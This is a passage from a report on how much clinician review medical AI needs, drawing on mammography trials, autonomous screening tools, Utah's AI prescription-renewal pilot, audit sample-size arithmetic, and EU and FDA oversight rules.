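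MASAI is strong evidence that a hospital can have one radiologist instead of two read most mammograms without a large increase in missed cancers. It does not show how much of the result came from the choice of one or two readers, because the radiologists also had the AI's scores and marks. Most of the 16 radiologists were experienced, and all the reading took place at one centre. The second reader could also see the first reader's assessment, as is normal there, so the two readings were not independent.

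A low score does not rule out cancer. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that only about 45% of interval cancers had received a score of 10 at the earlier screening. The rest would have gone to a single reader under MASAI's rule. A second reader could not have caught all of these, since Lång and colleagues cite studies in which only 20–30% of interval cancers showed highly suspicious signs on the earlier mammogram.

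### What PRAIM adds

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. Two radiologists still read every examination. Software from the company Vara tagged 57% of examinations as normal. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it prompted a second look after a radiologist had judged the images clear.

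After statistical adjustment, screening with AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. The second looks led to 204 cancer diagnoses. But PRAIM was observational, and radiologists chose whether to use the AI viewer for each examination. Some used it for examinations tagged normal and switched to other software for the rest, which left more of the cancers in the comparison group. The researchers replaced their original analysis with one that corrected for this. Several checks supported the corrected result, but it is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide. Some of the paper's authors also worked for Vara.

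In PRAIM, radiologists found 45 cancers among the 262,055 examinations the AI had confidently tagged normal, or about one in 5,800. They found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 of these examinations when at least one of the two radiologists had used the AI viewer, and 2.3 per 10,000 when neither had. The tag may have made readers less careful, since they spent a median of 16 seconds on examinations tagged normal and 30 seconds on unclassified ones. With only 45 cancers and no randomisation, chance or differences between the women could also explain the gap in detection rates. The true number of cancers the AI dismissed is probably higher, because the study had not yet counted interval cancers.

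### Five levels of autonomy

In both mammography studies, a radiologist still made the final decision. *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action* (Liu and Liu, *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 24 November 2026) proposes a scale for deciding when software may act without a clinician's final decision. The apixaban examples in the table are hypothetical.

| Level | Name | Example |
|---|---|---|
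| A0 | Informational support | Shows the dosing guideline |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Recommends halving this patient's dose |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepares the new prescription for a doctor to approve |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Halves the dose itself under conditions set in advance |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manages the treatment over time and adapts its own approach |

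The level applies to a particular action in a particular workflow, not to the whole product, so one tool could be at A3 for booking blood tests and at A1 for changing doses. The most important boundaries are between A1 and A2 and between A2 and A3. At A2, the software begins to prepare actions that can take effect, so a clinician must give explicit and informed approval in each case. At A3, the software no longer needs approval for each case.

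To move an action up a level, a hospital would record what the software may do and under which conditions, and make a safety case that links this permission to evidence from its own setting. If the conditions no longer held, the hospital would withhold the action, move it down a level or suspend it. For example, it might move dose changes back to A2 if the laboratory's kidney results stopped reaching the software. The authors stress that higher autonomy is optional and that A1 or A2 may remain the right level.

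The scale is a proposal, and nobody has yet shown that different hospitals would assign the same level to the same action. It also focuses more on who approves an action than on how well they check it. An action at A2, reviewed by a doctor who approves everything, may be no safer than the same action at A3 with a good audit.

A single task can be handled at different levels depending on the uncertainty of each case. *The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and Porter, 2025) proposes that AI act alone on cases that meet set criteria and support clinicians on the rest. In the graded scheme above, the cells marked "sample audit" would be at A3 and the others at A2 or below.

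### How many clean cases are enough?

Under the American Medical Association's framework for AI agents, AI must earn clinical authority through evidence (Bruce, 2026, *AMA*). In a sample audit, the simplest evidence is a run of reviewed cases with no serious error, though even a long run leaves some uncertainty about the error rate.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n randomly chosen cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives approximately:

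p = 3 ÷ n

After 300 cases with no serious errors, the hospital can be 95% confident that the serious error rate is below 1%. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, it needs about 3,000 such cases, or about 4,750 cases in total if one has a serious error.

The number of cases needed also depends on how much harm one error causes. In the earlier example, a generalist's review stopped being worthwhile when the expected harm fell below about $17. Dividing that figure by the harm of one error gives the highest error rate at which the hospital could rely on an audit.

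| Harm an error would do | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| $300 | 5.6% | 54 |
| $3,000 | 0.56% | 540 |
| $30,000 | 0.056% | 5,400 |

The cases must come from the group whose review the hospital wants to relax. Clean results from flagged cases are weak evidence about errors in unflagged ones. The cases should also be reasonably independent, because 3,000 summaries from one ward may repeat the same few situations.

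The rule also assumes that the auditor recognises every serious error. An auditor who catches 60% of them needs to review 5,000 cases without finding one to show a serious-error rate below 0.1%. One who catches 15.8%, like the junior clinicians in the experiment Ashoo describes, needs about 19,000. A hospital can estimate the auditor's detection rate by planting known errors in the sample, as long as it removes them before anyone acts on them.

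The hospital also cannot restart its count after each error and wait for a clean run. With enough attempts, even a system with an unacceptable error rate will eventually produce 3,000 clean cases in a row. A restart is justified only if the hospital has changed the system to fix the cause of the error, because it is then testing a new system.

### Relaxing review and restoring it

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 low-uncertainty summaries a week, and a serious error would do $3,000 of harm. In the first week, clinicians read every summary and find no serious errors. The upper bound on the error rate is then 0.3%, below the 0.56% limit, so the hospital begins to release summaries and audits a random half. After four more weeks without a serious error, it has reviewed 3,000 summaries and the bound is 0.1%, so it reduces the audit to 10%.

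A hospital that has shown its system's error rate to be low still needs a continuing audit large enough to detect a decline quickly. If the error rate rises to 1%, an auditor who recognises every error has a 95% chance of finding at least one within about 300 cases. If the hospital audits 100 of its 1,000 cases a week, this takes three weeks, during which the system produces about 30 errors. If it audits only 1% of cases, this takes 30 weeks, and the system produces about 300 errors.

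A model update can make earlier evidence obsolete. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that the older version gave 87.1% of screen-detected cancers a score of 10, compared with 93.5% for the newer one. Under MASAI's rule, about 64 in every 1,000 of these cancers would move from one reader to two. That change is welcome, but another update could move cancers from two readers to one, and the score on the screen would look the same. Vara changed its AI models three times during PRAIM's 20 months, so the study's results are an average over several versions.

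After an update, the safest course is to reset the count of clean cases to zero and restore full review until there is enough evidence on the new version. Full review would last less than a week in the example, but more than five weeks for errors that do $30,000 of harm.

Stored cases can shorten the process. Lång and colleagues planned to keep MASAI's mammograms so that researchers could run new versions of the AI on them and compare the results with the known outcomes. A hospital could do the same with its audited cases and ask experts to review only those where the new version gives a different answer. This saves less work with discharge summaries, because a new model will word almost every one differently. Experts cannot tell from stored cases how clinicians will respond to the new version or how it will handle patients unlike those in the archive, so the hospital must resume some review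 of new cases before it relaxes review again.

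## Where has case-by-case human review been dropped, and what happened?

The Swedish and German mammography studies had at least one radiologist read every scan. A few other clinical AI systems can give patients a result before any clinician has looked at their case, including systems that screen people with diabetes for eye disease, report normal chest X-rays and discharge patients with harmless moles. Since January 2026, the US state of Utah has been testing whether AI can renew prescriptions, though physicians were still approving every renewal about seven months later.

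### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices any loss of sight. In 2018, the FDA, the US medical regulator, authorised IDx-DR, software that screens for this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a family practice photograph both eyes, and the software either refers the patient to an eye specialist or advises another test in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor to judge, it gives no result and the patient needs an ordinary eye examination. The tool is only for adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinal damage, and it does not check for other eye diseases.

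Before the authorisation, Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software at ten US primary care sites. They set the pass marks in advance at 85% sensitivity and 82.5% specificity. Graders at an independent reading centre supplied the reference standard, using wider photographs and three-dimensional scans that the software did not have.

| | More than mild disease | Mild disease or none |
|---|---|---|
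| Software referred the patient | 173 | 65 |
| Software cleared the patient | 25 | 556 |

The software missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease (12.6%), so about 4% of the 581 patients it cleared should have seen a specialist. Ophthalmologists may miss more. Lim and colleagues compared a rival system, EyeArt, with ophthalmologists who examined patients through dilated pupils. The ophthalmologists identified 28% of the patients whom a reading centre graded as having more than mild disease, while EyeArt identified 96%. However, the ophthalmologists raised almost no false alarms, and they had to judge a living eye in a few minutes, whereas the graders could study photographs.

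A miss rate of one in eight is tolerable here partly because the disease usually develops over years. A patient the software wrongly clears should get another test 12 months later, if the practice calls them back.

### Normal chest X-rays and harmless moles

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report chest X-rays without a radiologist when it classifies them as normal with high confidence. It sends the rest to a radiologist. Plesner and colleagues tested it on past X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals, with thoracic radiologists setting the reference standard. The software would have reported 130 of the X-rays as normal. Ten of these were abnormal, including one with a critical finding.

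The software missed 10 of 1,100 abnormal X-rays (0.9%), whereas the radiologists' original reports had missed 299 of 1,078 (28%). For critical findings, it missed 1 of 617 and the radiologists missed 39 of 597. It kept its misses low by clearing very few patients. It sent 309 of the 429 normal X-rays to a radiologist, so the hospitals would have saved less than a tenth of their reading. The saving would be larger at a clinic where most X-rays are normal. The study replayed old cases, so it could not show whether anything changes once radiologists no longer see the X-rays that the software clears.

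In England, some hospitals use DERM, software from Skin Analytics, to assess moles and other marks that a family doctor suspects may be cancer. Staff photograph the mark through a magnifying lens attached to a phone. If the software classes the mark as benign, the hospital can discharge the patient without a dermatologist's review. A dermatologist assesses all other cases. In 2025, NICE, which advises the NHS on treatments and technology, recommended DERM on condition that the NHS collects more evidence while using it. One gap in the evidence was how well DERM performs on black and brown skin.

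Misses are harder to count for skin lesions than for X-rays. Few discharged patients have a biopsy, so a missed melanoma is found only if the patient returns. The share of discharges that were correct can also mislead. If 2% of referred lesions were melanomas, a program that discharged everyone would be right about melanoma 98% of the time. A hospital needs to know what share of all melanomas the software missed, which means following up discharged patients through cancer records.

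In all three tasks, the software answers one question about one set of images, and experts can check the answer afterwards with better scans, a panel of readers or a biopsy. The software refers patients whose results are uncertain, and an unnecessary referral takes up an appointment or a few minutes of a radiologist's time. Developers can therefore set the cut-off to produce many false alarms and few misses.

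### Repeat prescriptions in Utah

Renewing a prescription fits this pattern much less well. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax a state rule for one company for a limited time, an arrangement known as a regulatory sandbox. It has agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology company, use an AI chatbot to renew about 190 common drugs for 30, 60 or 90 days. The chatbot may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure:

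1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The software looks up the patient in Surescripts, a national database of prescriptions. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a physician.
3. The chatbot asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
4. The software either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician.

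The agreement withdraws physicians' review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month |

The Office has since made the first phase stricter. According to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of drugs now needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can move to phase two, and the Office must approve the move.

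Utah had little evidence about renewals when the pilot began. The only publication on Doctronic's technology was a paper by the company's own scientists, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). In 500 telehealth consultations, the AI's diagnosis matched the human doctor's 80% of the time. That is weak evidence of whether the AI can tell when a patient should stop taking a drug. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine at the University of Pennsylvania, argued that the state should have demanded data on refills before the launch. Utah is instead collecting those data during phase one, while physicians can still stop a bad renewal.

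### How often did physicians agree?

The state published results for the first five months in May 2026. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician. The physicians who reviewed the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information about the rest, such as a laboratory result. A second physician then reviewed the disputed cases. At least one of the two physicians considered renewal appropriate in 97% of the recommended renewals, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The table converts these percentages into cases.

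| Of every 100 requests | Cases |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal and the first physician agreed | 66 |
| AI recommended renewal and only the second physician agreed | 4 |
| AI recommended renewal and neither physician agreed | 2 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought this appropriate | 19 |
| AI passed the case on, and the physician thought this too cautious | 9 |

The 97% figure favors the AI because the second physician reviewed only renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the approval rate but not lower it. Suppose the second physician had reviewed every recommended renewal and, like the first, questioned 9% of them. Since both physicians questioned 3%, at least one would have questioned 15% (9 + 9 − 3), and both would have approved only 85%.

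These figures don't measure how often the AI was wrong. A physician who asks for a blood test has not shown that the renewal was wrong, and one who approves a renewal may have missed the same problem as the AI. *Healthcare AI*, the state's slides for the medical board, reports that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with one another. That is reassuring about the AI's judgement on the information it had, but the physicians used the same information, which the AI had gathered, so they would not catch a bleeding ulcer that a patient forgot to mention.

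The reviewers also worked for Doctronic, and Fierce Healthcare warns that the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

In an earlier update, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Office said that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident in about three months. Doctronic had rated the risk from its disagreements with physicians as none, minor or minor-to-moderate. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, which the Office thought unlikely to harm ordinary users. The Office did not yet have robust evidence that the pilot benefited patients.

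A physician approved every renewal during the period these safety results cover, so they can show what the AI would have done alone but not what happens to patients without that review. Doctronic may also change the system before it starts acting without review. Co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals, because physicians often found it too cautious. If it does, agreement rates from the more cautious version will no longer describe the system in use. In its data sheet, quoted by TechTarget, the state welcomes the caution and says "we aren't rushing" to reduce it.

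### What a prescription database cannot show

In *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the Office examined whether the AI should have to consult a patient's medical record. Surescripts can show that a patient collected a drug, but it does not reliably show the patient's latest kidney tests, blood pressure or allergies, or whether a doctor stopped the drug at a recent visit. The Office acknowledges that this information matters most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot covers.

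Apixaban, the blood thinner whose dose a doctor halved in this report's running example, is on Doctronic's list. If the patient had collected the new 2.5 mg tablets, the database check should reveal the change and send the case to a physician. But if the patient had only the old bottle and the lower dose appeared only in the hospital's notes, the photograph and the database would both show 5 mg. The AI, and any physician who reviewed its summary, would then depend on the patient to mention the change or the kidney problem behind it.

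The Office decided not to require access to the patient's record. About 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude the people who most need another way to get their drugs. The Office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or book a free video appointment, and note why some decline.

The Office also argued that people already renew prescriptions with little information. A pharmacist in Utah can supply an emergency refill from the pharmacy's own file, and doctors covering for colleagues often approve queued requests after a brief look. The comparison is fair about the information each prescriber has, but it doesn't cover how often each makes a mistake. The Office cites no measured error rate for human renewals, so nobody can tell whether the AI is more or less safe than the service it would replace.

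The Office argued in part that the list of drugs already excluded those that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the same memorandum proposes that patients on apixaban see a physician and have their kidney function checked after about 90 days, and that current laboratory values be on file before later renewals. For chlorthalidone, a diuretic, it proposes a blood test within 30 days of the first refill. These proposals are sensible, but they suggest that the medical record matters for some drugs still on the list.

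### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of it only after it went live. They argued that every refill requires a clinician to reassess the dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who skip that reassessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

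The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials argued that the pilot was already operating safely because a licensed physician reviewed every decision. They invited the board to review the data with them and said they could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told News From The States that the company was taking part in the process as designed, with safeguards and physicians involved.

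The state's answer deals with the risk in phase one but does not settle whether later phases will be safe, and the pilot exists to reach those phases. The board's argument also has a weakness, because it describes how a careful physician handles a refill, while the Office's account of doctors working through a queue suggests that many refills get much less attention.

Other critics have focused on evidence and accountability. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) argued that renewal often requires individual judgement about overdue tests and new side effects. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, thought the pilot deserved "thoughtful analysis—not dismissal out of hand", but objected that nobody had planned an independent evaluation. Mello also pointed out that Doctronic's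 terms of service disclaimed liability for harm. The Office found that the terms limited most claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, and proposed that the limit not apply to the pilot's renewals.

The criticism has changed the pilot. The board now has a working group that meets regularly with the Office, and the Office forbids companies from broadly disclaiming liability for medical harm. The Office has also removed two drugs from the list, including flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The pilot was still in phase one about seven months after its launch. The Office gives the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026, and extending it requires a new decision.

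### Are 250 prescriptions enough?

If physicians review 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could be as high as 1.2% (3 ÷ 250). Another 1,000 clean cases in phase two would lower that limit to 0.24%. In the previous section's example, where an error could cause a major bleed, a hospital needed about 5,400 clean cases before replacing full review with an audit. Blood thinners would have only 1,250 cases, even if they had to complete both phases as a separate group.

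The agreement's section on case review lists what Doctronic must measure, such as how often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no pass marks. Under the Office's later guidance, a tool must ordinarily reach a numerical rate of agreement with clinicians before review becomes lighter. An agreement rate counts all disagreements equally, so a tool could reach 97% and still make its few mistakes on the most dangerous drugs. A separate limit on serious errors for each group of drugs would address this.

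Phase three would detect a decline slowly. Suppose the AI renewed 1,000 prescriptions a month and ten were seriously wrong. A random 5% sample would miss all ten in about 60% of months, and a 10% sample would miss them all in about 35%. Pharmacists and patients could still report problems. The company also plans to have an LLM judge review every conversation, but that review would not catch a dose change that nobody mentioned.

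Referral is also a less safe default for prescriptions than for X-rays. A patient who waits two weeks for an appointment may run out of a drug that prevents strokes. The Office cites an estimate that about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States are associated with patients not taking their drugs as prescribed. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting the prescription, including cost and missing refills. AI renewal could therefore help with only part of the problem, but a system that sends too many patients to a physician still harms health as well as costing money.

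### Acne cream and the cost of a mistake

In September 2026, Utah launched a pilot that gives AI a wider task with lower stakes. Nolla Health's app can issue a first prescription for acne, whereas Doctronic can only renew what a clinician has already prescribed. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that the app serves only adults, does not treat severe acne and offers only creams and other treatments applied to the skin. It chooses from approved treatment plans using facial photographs and answers to set questions.

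A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily. After that, physicians check a sample each week. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations in earlier use, but the company's agreement rate does not measure how many recommendations were harmful.

Even if reviewers found no serious errors in 100 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. That may be acceptable for acne cream, because most mistakes with a cream are cheap to put right, and in the previous section's example an error that did $300 of harm needed only 54 cases without an error. A mistake could do much more harm if the spot was not acne, or if the patient was pregnant and the treatment was unsafe in pregnancy, so reviewers should look hardest for those cases.

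The contrast with apixaban suggests that an AI's freedom to act, such as whether it can start a drug or only renew one, is a poor guide to how much review it needs. A narrow task can be dangerous if one mistake can cause a major bleed and the evidence of that mistake is in a record the AI never sees. The Office says it is less willing to test a use when a wrong answer would do great harm that is hard to undo. Including blood thinners is hard to reconcile with that principle unless the extra blood tests and physician visits the Office has proposed are in place.

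### What happens to oversight after launch?

Utah publishes its agreements, so anyone can see which reviews it has promised. Hospitals that adopt AI rarely disclose this information. *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none of the studies reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch. The reviewers proposed a six-point checklist covering a system from design to maintenance.

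The review does not establish Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live". Researchers often write up a project soon after launch, when there is little post-launch oversight to describe, and journals may not ask about it. A hospital's safety committee might review its AI every month without publishing the minutes. Doctors may also report faults informally, which would not count as a formal mechanism.

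Twelve studies are also too few to describe hospitals in general. Even if they were a random sample, finding no formal mechanism in any of them would be compatible with up to 22% of such studies reporting one. Hospitals that take part in published research could easily have better oversight than average.

The result is still worrying, because a hospital with a good system for continuing review would have reason to mention it, and other hospitals could not copy the system unless it did. To find out how common such systems are, researchers would have to ask hospitals for their records. They could check how many outputs clinicians had audited in the past year, how many serious errors those audits found, and whether anyone had the authority to switch the software off.

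## What do regulators and professional bodies ask of the human reviewer?

From August 2028, EU law will require that a person be able to overrule or stop many AI medical devices. US federal law has no such general requirement. When the FDA decides which software to regulate, it considers whether a clinician can check the software's reasoning. In 2026, it also consulted on testing generative AI in a way similar to how doctors are tested. Neither the EU nor the FDA specifies how much human review a system with a given error rate needs.

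### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Manufacturers must design these systems so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse the output in any particular case
- interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure

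Article 26 adds a duty for the hospital, which must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Reviewers can make little use of the power to override an output if they can't find its mistakes. To check a discharge summary, for example, they need the ward notes behind it and time to read them.

Medical devices count as high-risk if an outside body must assess them before sale, as it must for most software that diagnoses disease or recommends treatment. A scribe that only writes notes may not be a medical device. The duty was to apply to medical devices from August 2027, but a 2026 amendment postponed it to 2 August 2028. For software that triages emergency patients, which the Act lists separately, the duty applies from 2 December 2027. Devices already on sale when the duty begins are exempt unless their design changes significantly.

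Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to the system's risk, autonomy and context of use, but sets no minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch. Awareness of automation bias may achieve little, since physicians with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when a chatbot gave them flawed suggestions. Article 14 specifies a number of reviewers for only one use, remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match. It has no such rule for mammograms, although European screening guidelines recommend two readers.

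### When the clinician's ability to check keeps software unregulated

A 2016 US law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions, and the FDA's January 2026 guidance explains how the agency applies them. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with ordinary medical information, such as patient records and guidelines, and advise health professionals rather than patients. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software.

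The last condition makes the clinician the safeguard. A program that recommends halving a patient's apixaban could be exempt if it shows the kidney results and the guideline behind that advice. Without showing any reasons, it would be a device. Software for urgent decisions is also likely to fail the condition, because the clinician may have no time to check. The 2026 guidance is more lenient than the previous version about software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA now says it does not intend to enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

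A product meets the condition if a clinician *can* check its advice, even if most users never do. The exemption therefore gives the least federal scrutiny to software that depends heavily on its reviewers. This would be reasonable if reviewers usually caught the errors, but their detection rates vary too widely to assume that.

The exemption also affects what companies build. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are "dancing around the FDA-regulated space". Companies have concentrated on administrative tools and on following up established guidelines while they wait for clearer rules.

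### The FDA's idea of a competency test

In August 2026, the FDA asked for comments on *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither a rule nor draft guidance. Formal policy could be months or years away, according to a briefing by the law firm Covington, *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

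The FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices places each function of a device on a grid. One axis shows how independently the function acts, from giving general information to acting without supervision. The other shows how much harm could result from relying on a wrong output. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies through FDA review, describes some of the examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy is low-risk, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care is high-risk, though both only provide information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

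Regulators may rank a device for patients as higher risk than the same device for clinicians, because patients are less able to check its output. Adding "talk to your doctor" does not make the device's advice less directive.

*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the grid to the usual way of assessing device risk, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. In this reading, harm becomes more likely as the device becomes more autonomous and oversight decreases. But however a device is labelled, it is close to autonomous if its supervisors approve almost everything.

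The paper's term for its approach to testing is "competency-based". Medicine does not test a doctor on every case the doctor might meet, and the FDA reasons that nobody can test a generative device on every possible input either. Developers would instead put the finished product through two stages:

1. **Benchmarking.** The device takes standard tests covering ten areas, such as drug doses, recognition of emergencies and performance across groups of patients.
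2. **Clinical confirmation.** Developers test the device under more realistic conditions, by one of five methods that range from replaying past cases to a prospective trial.

Several of the ten areas concern how the device and its reviewer interact. One covers calibration, uncertainty and deferral, and treats false confidence about contested or outdated information as a safety failure. Another includes whether the way the device communicates encourages automation bias. A third, for devices that carry out several steps by themselves, includes stopping for human approval before an irreversible action.

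A device could do well on all of these and still have reviewers who miss its mistakes. Replaying old cases cannot reveal this, and neither can a "shadow deployment", in which the device runs in a real clinic but staff never see its output. For a device that works under supervision, somebody has to observe clinicians using it and count how many of its errors they correct.

The FDA also asks what standard a device should meet. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) quotes two options, a panel of qualified clinicians or "a median clinician in practice". The paper also suggests that, depending on the intended use, developers could assess the clinician and the device together. Joint assessment suits a supervised device better, but a good average for the pair could still hide how poorly the clinician catches errors, because the device's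 correct advice also raises the average.

Either comparison could require a large trial. Suppose clinicians and the device are each wrong in 5% of cases, and the FDA wants 95% confidence that the device's error rate is less than one percentage point higher than the clinicians'. A trial with separate groups of patients would need about 5,900 in each group for an 80% chance of showing this. Testing both on the same cases would usually require fewer patients. The FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes.

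### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device before sale if the manufacturer monitors it closely afterwards. Monitoring could include repeating the benchmarks, having independent clinicians review a sample of real outputs, and watching for a decline in performance. Innolitics strongly favours this approach. It argues that a study before launch tests only one version of a model on one group of patients, whereas monitoring can find failures nobody predicted. Innolitics also has an interest in the change because it works for manufacturers, who would save money.

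However, monitoring, like any audit after the fact, is far better suited to devices whose mistakes are easy to reverse than to devices that can cause a stroke or a major bleed. Lenz adds that the FDA's device centre has suggested similar trades before but has been reluctant to make them, and that some of the monitoring ideas may need new legal powers.

The FDA also asks whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. In its paper, the agency would expect an LLM that grades a device's answers to be independent of both the device's manufacturer and the underlying model's developer. This is a sensible safeguard, though models from different companies can still make the same mistakes.

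According to MedTech Dive, a pilot called TEMPO already exempts companies from the usual authorisation before sale while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy by phone through an AI voice agent. A therapist cannot intercept a harmful sentence unless someone is listening to the call, so safety depends on the system's own limits and how quickly it transfers a patient in crisis to a person.

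The US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some AI but none with generative AI. Innolitics, however, points to UpDoc, a device cleared by the FDA in December 2025 that uses a language model under a clinician's supervision. The two may define generative AI devices differently, because UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol determines the medical steps. That design limits the effect a hallucination can have, so the reviewer has fewer kinds of error to look for.

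### Does any rule tie review to measured error?

None of the main rules and proposals does so.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | What determines the reviewer's role |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Law, but applies to medical devices from August 2028 | Risk, autonomy and context of use |
| FDA guidance on decision support | Current but not binding | Whether a clinician can check the basis of the advice |
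| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Comment period closed in October 2026 | How independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could do |
| Federation of State Medical Boards guidance | Advice to US state boards | The physician's professional duties |

The FDA's discussion paper comes closest, because it would test whether a device recognises its own uncertainty and defers to a clinician. But Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much testing or monitoring the FDA would expect in each part of the grid. It also does not set an error rate at which a sample audit could replace case-by-case review. Utah's prescription pilot goes further by making lighter review depend on the number of prescriptions reviewed and the rate of agreement with clinicians.

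Regulators have a good reason not to set one maximum error rate for all products. A 1% error rate may be acceptable for acne cream but not for blood thinners, and the same product may perform worse at a hospital with different patients. Regulators could still require manufacturers to report how many consequential errors remain after review, with an upper bound, and to explain why that number is acceptable for the intended use. The AI Act already requires instructions for high-risk systems to state their accuracy, but that figure does not show how many errors reviewers miss.

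### Who should answer for a missed error?

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the US boards that license and discipline doctors. Under its 2024 guidance, physicians are responsible for their use of AI and should be able to explain why they followed or rejected the AI's advice. The guidance concerns professional discipline, so it does not settle who should compensate a patient. In a malpractice case, a US court generally asks whether the doctor acted as a reasonable doctor would have, and a careful reviewer can miss an error without being negligent.

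Doctors' organisations worry that responsibility will fall on doctors alone. Law360 reports that Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association (AMA), objected to a new federal rule on discrimination by medical algorithms, saying that "solely the clinician" would be liable for the harm. That overstates the rule, which also covers hospitals and insurers that receive federal money. The complaint is partly fair, though, because the rule does not directly cover developers that receive no federal money.

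The FDA's 2026 consultation drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Provider groups argue that technology companies should be responsible for the safety and performance of their tools because they are best equipped to evaluate them (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, a telehealth lobby group, also called for manufacturers to be accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*). The American Hospital Association had already written to the FDA asking for standards that would have vendors and developers measure how devices perform after installation (AHA, 2025).

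These groups would benefit from moving liability to someone else, but their argument is sound for errors only a developer can prevent. A developer can correct a faulty model for every hospital at once, instead of leaving doctors to correct outputs one at a time. Developers also know when the model has changed, although they may depend on another company for that information. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that device makers would remain responsible for demonstrating safety even if the developer of the underlying model gave the FDA confidential information about it.

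The hospital, not the manufacturer, decides where to use a tool and how long staff have to check its output. If a doctor must sign 60 summaries a day and each takes three minutes to check properly, checking them takes three hours. A hospital that allows one hour has accepted that most summaries will not be properly checked.

One way to divide responsibility is by who could most easily have prevented the error. In the apixaban case, that depends on why the wrong dose reached the patient.

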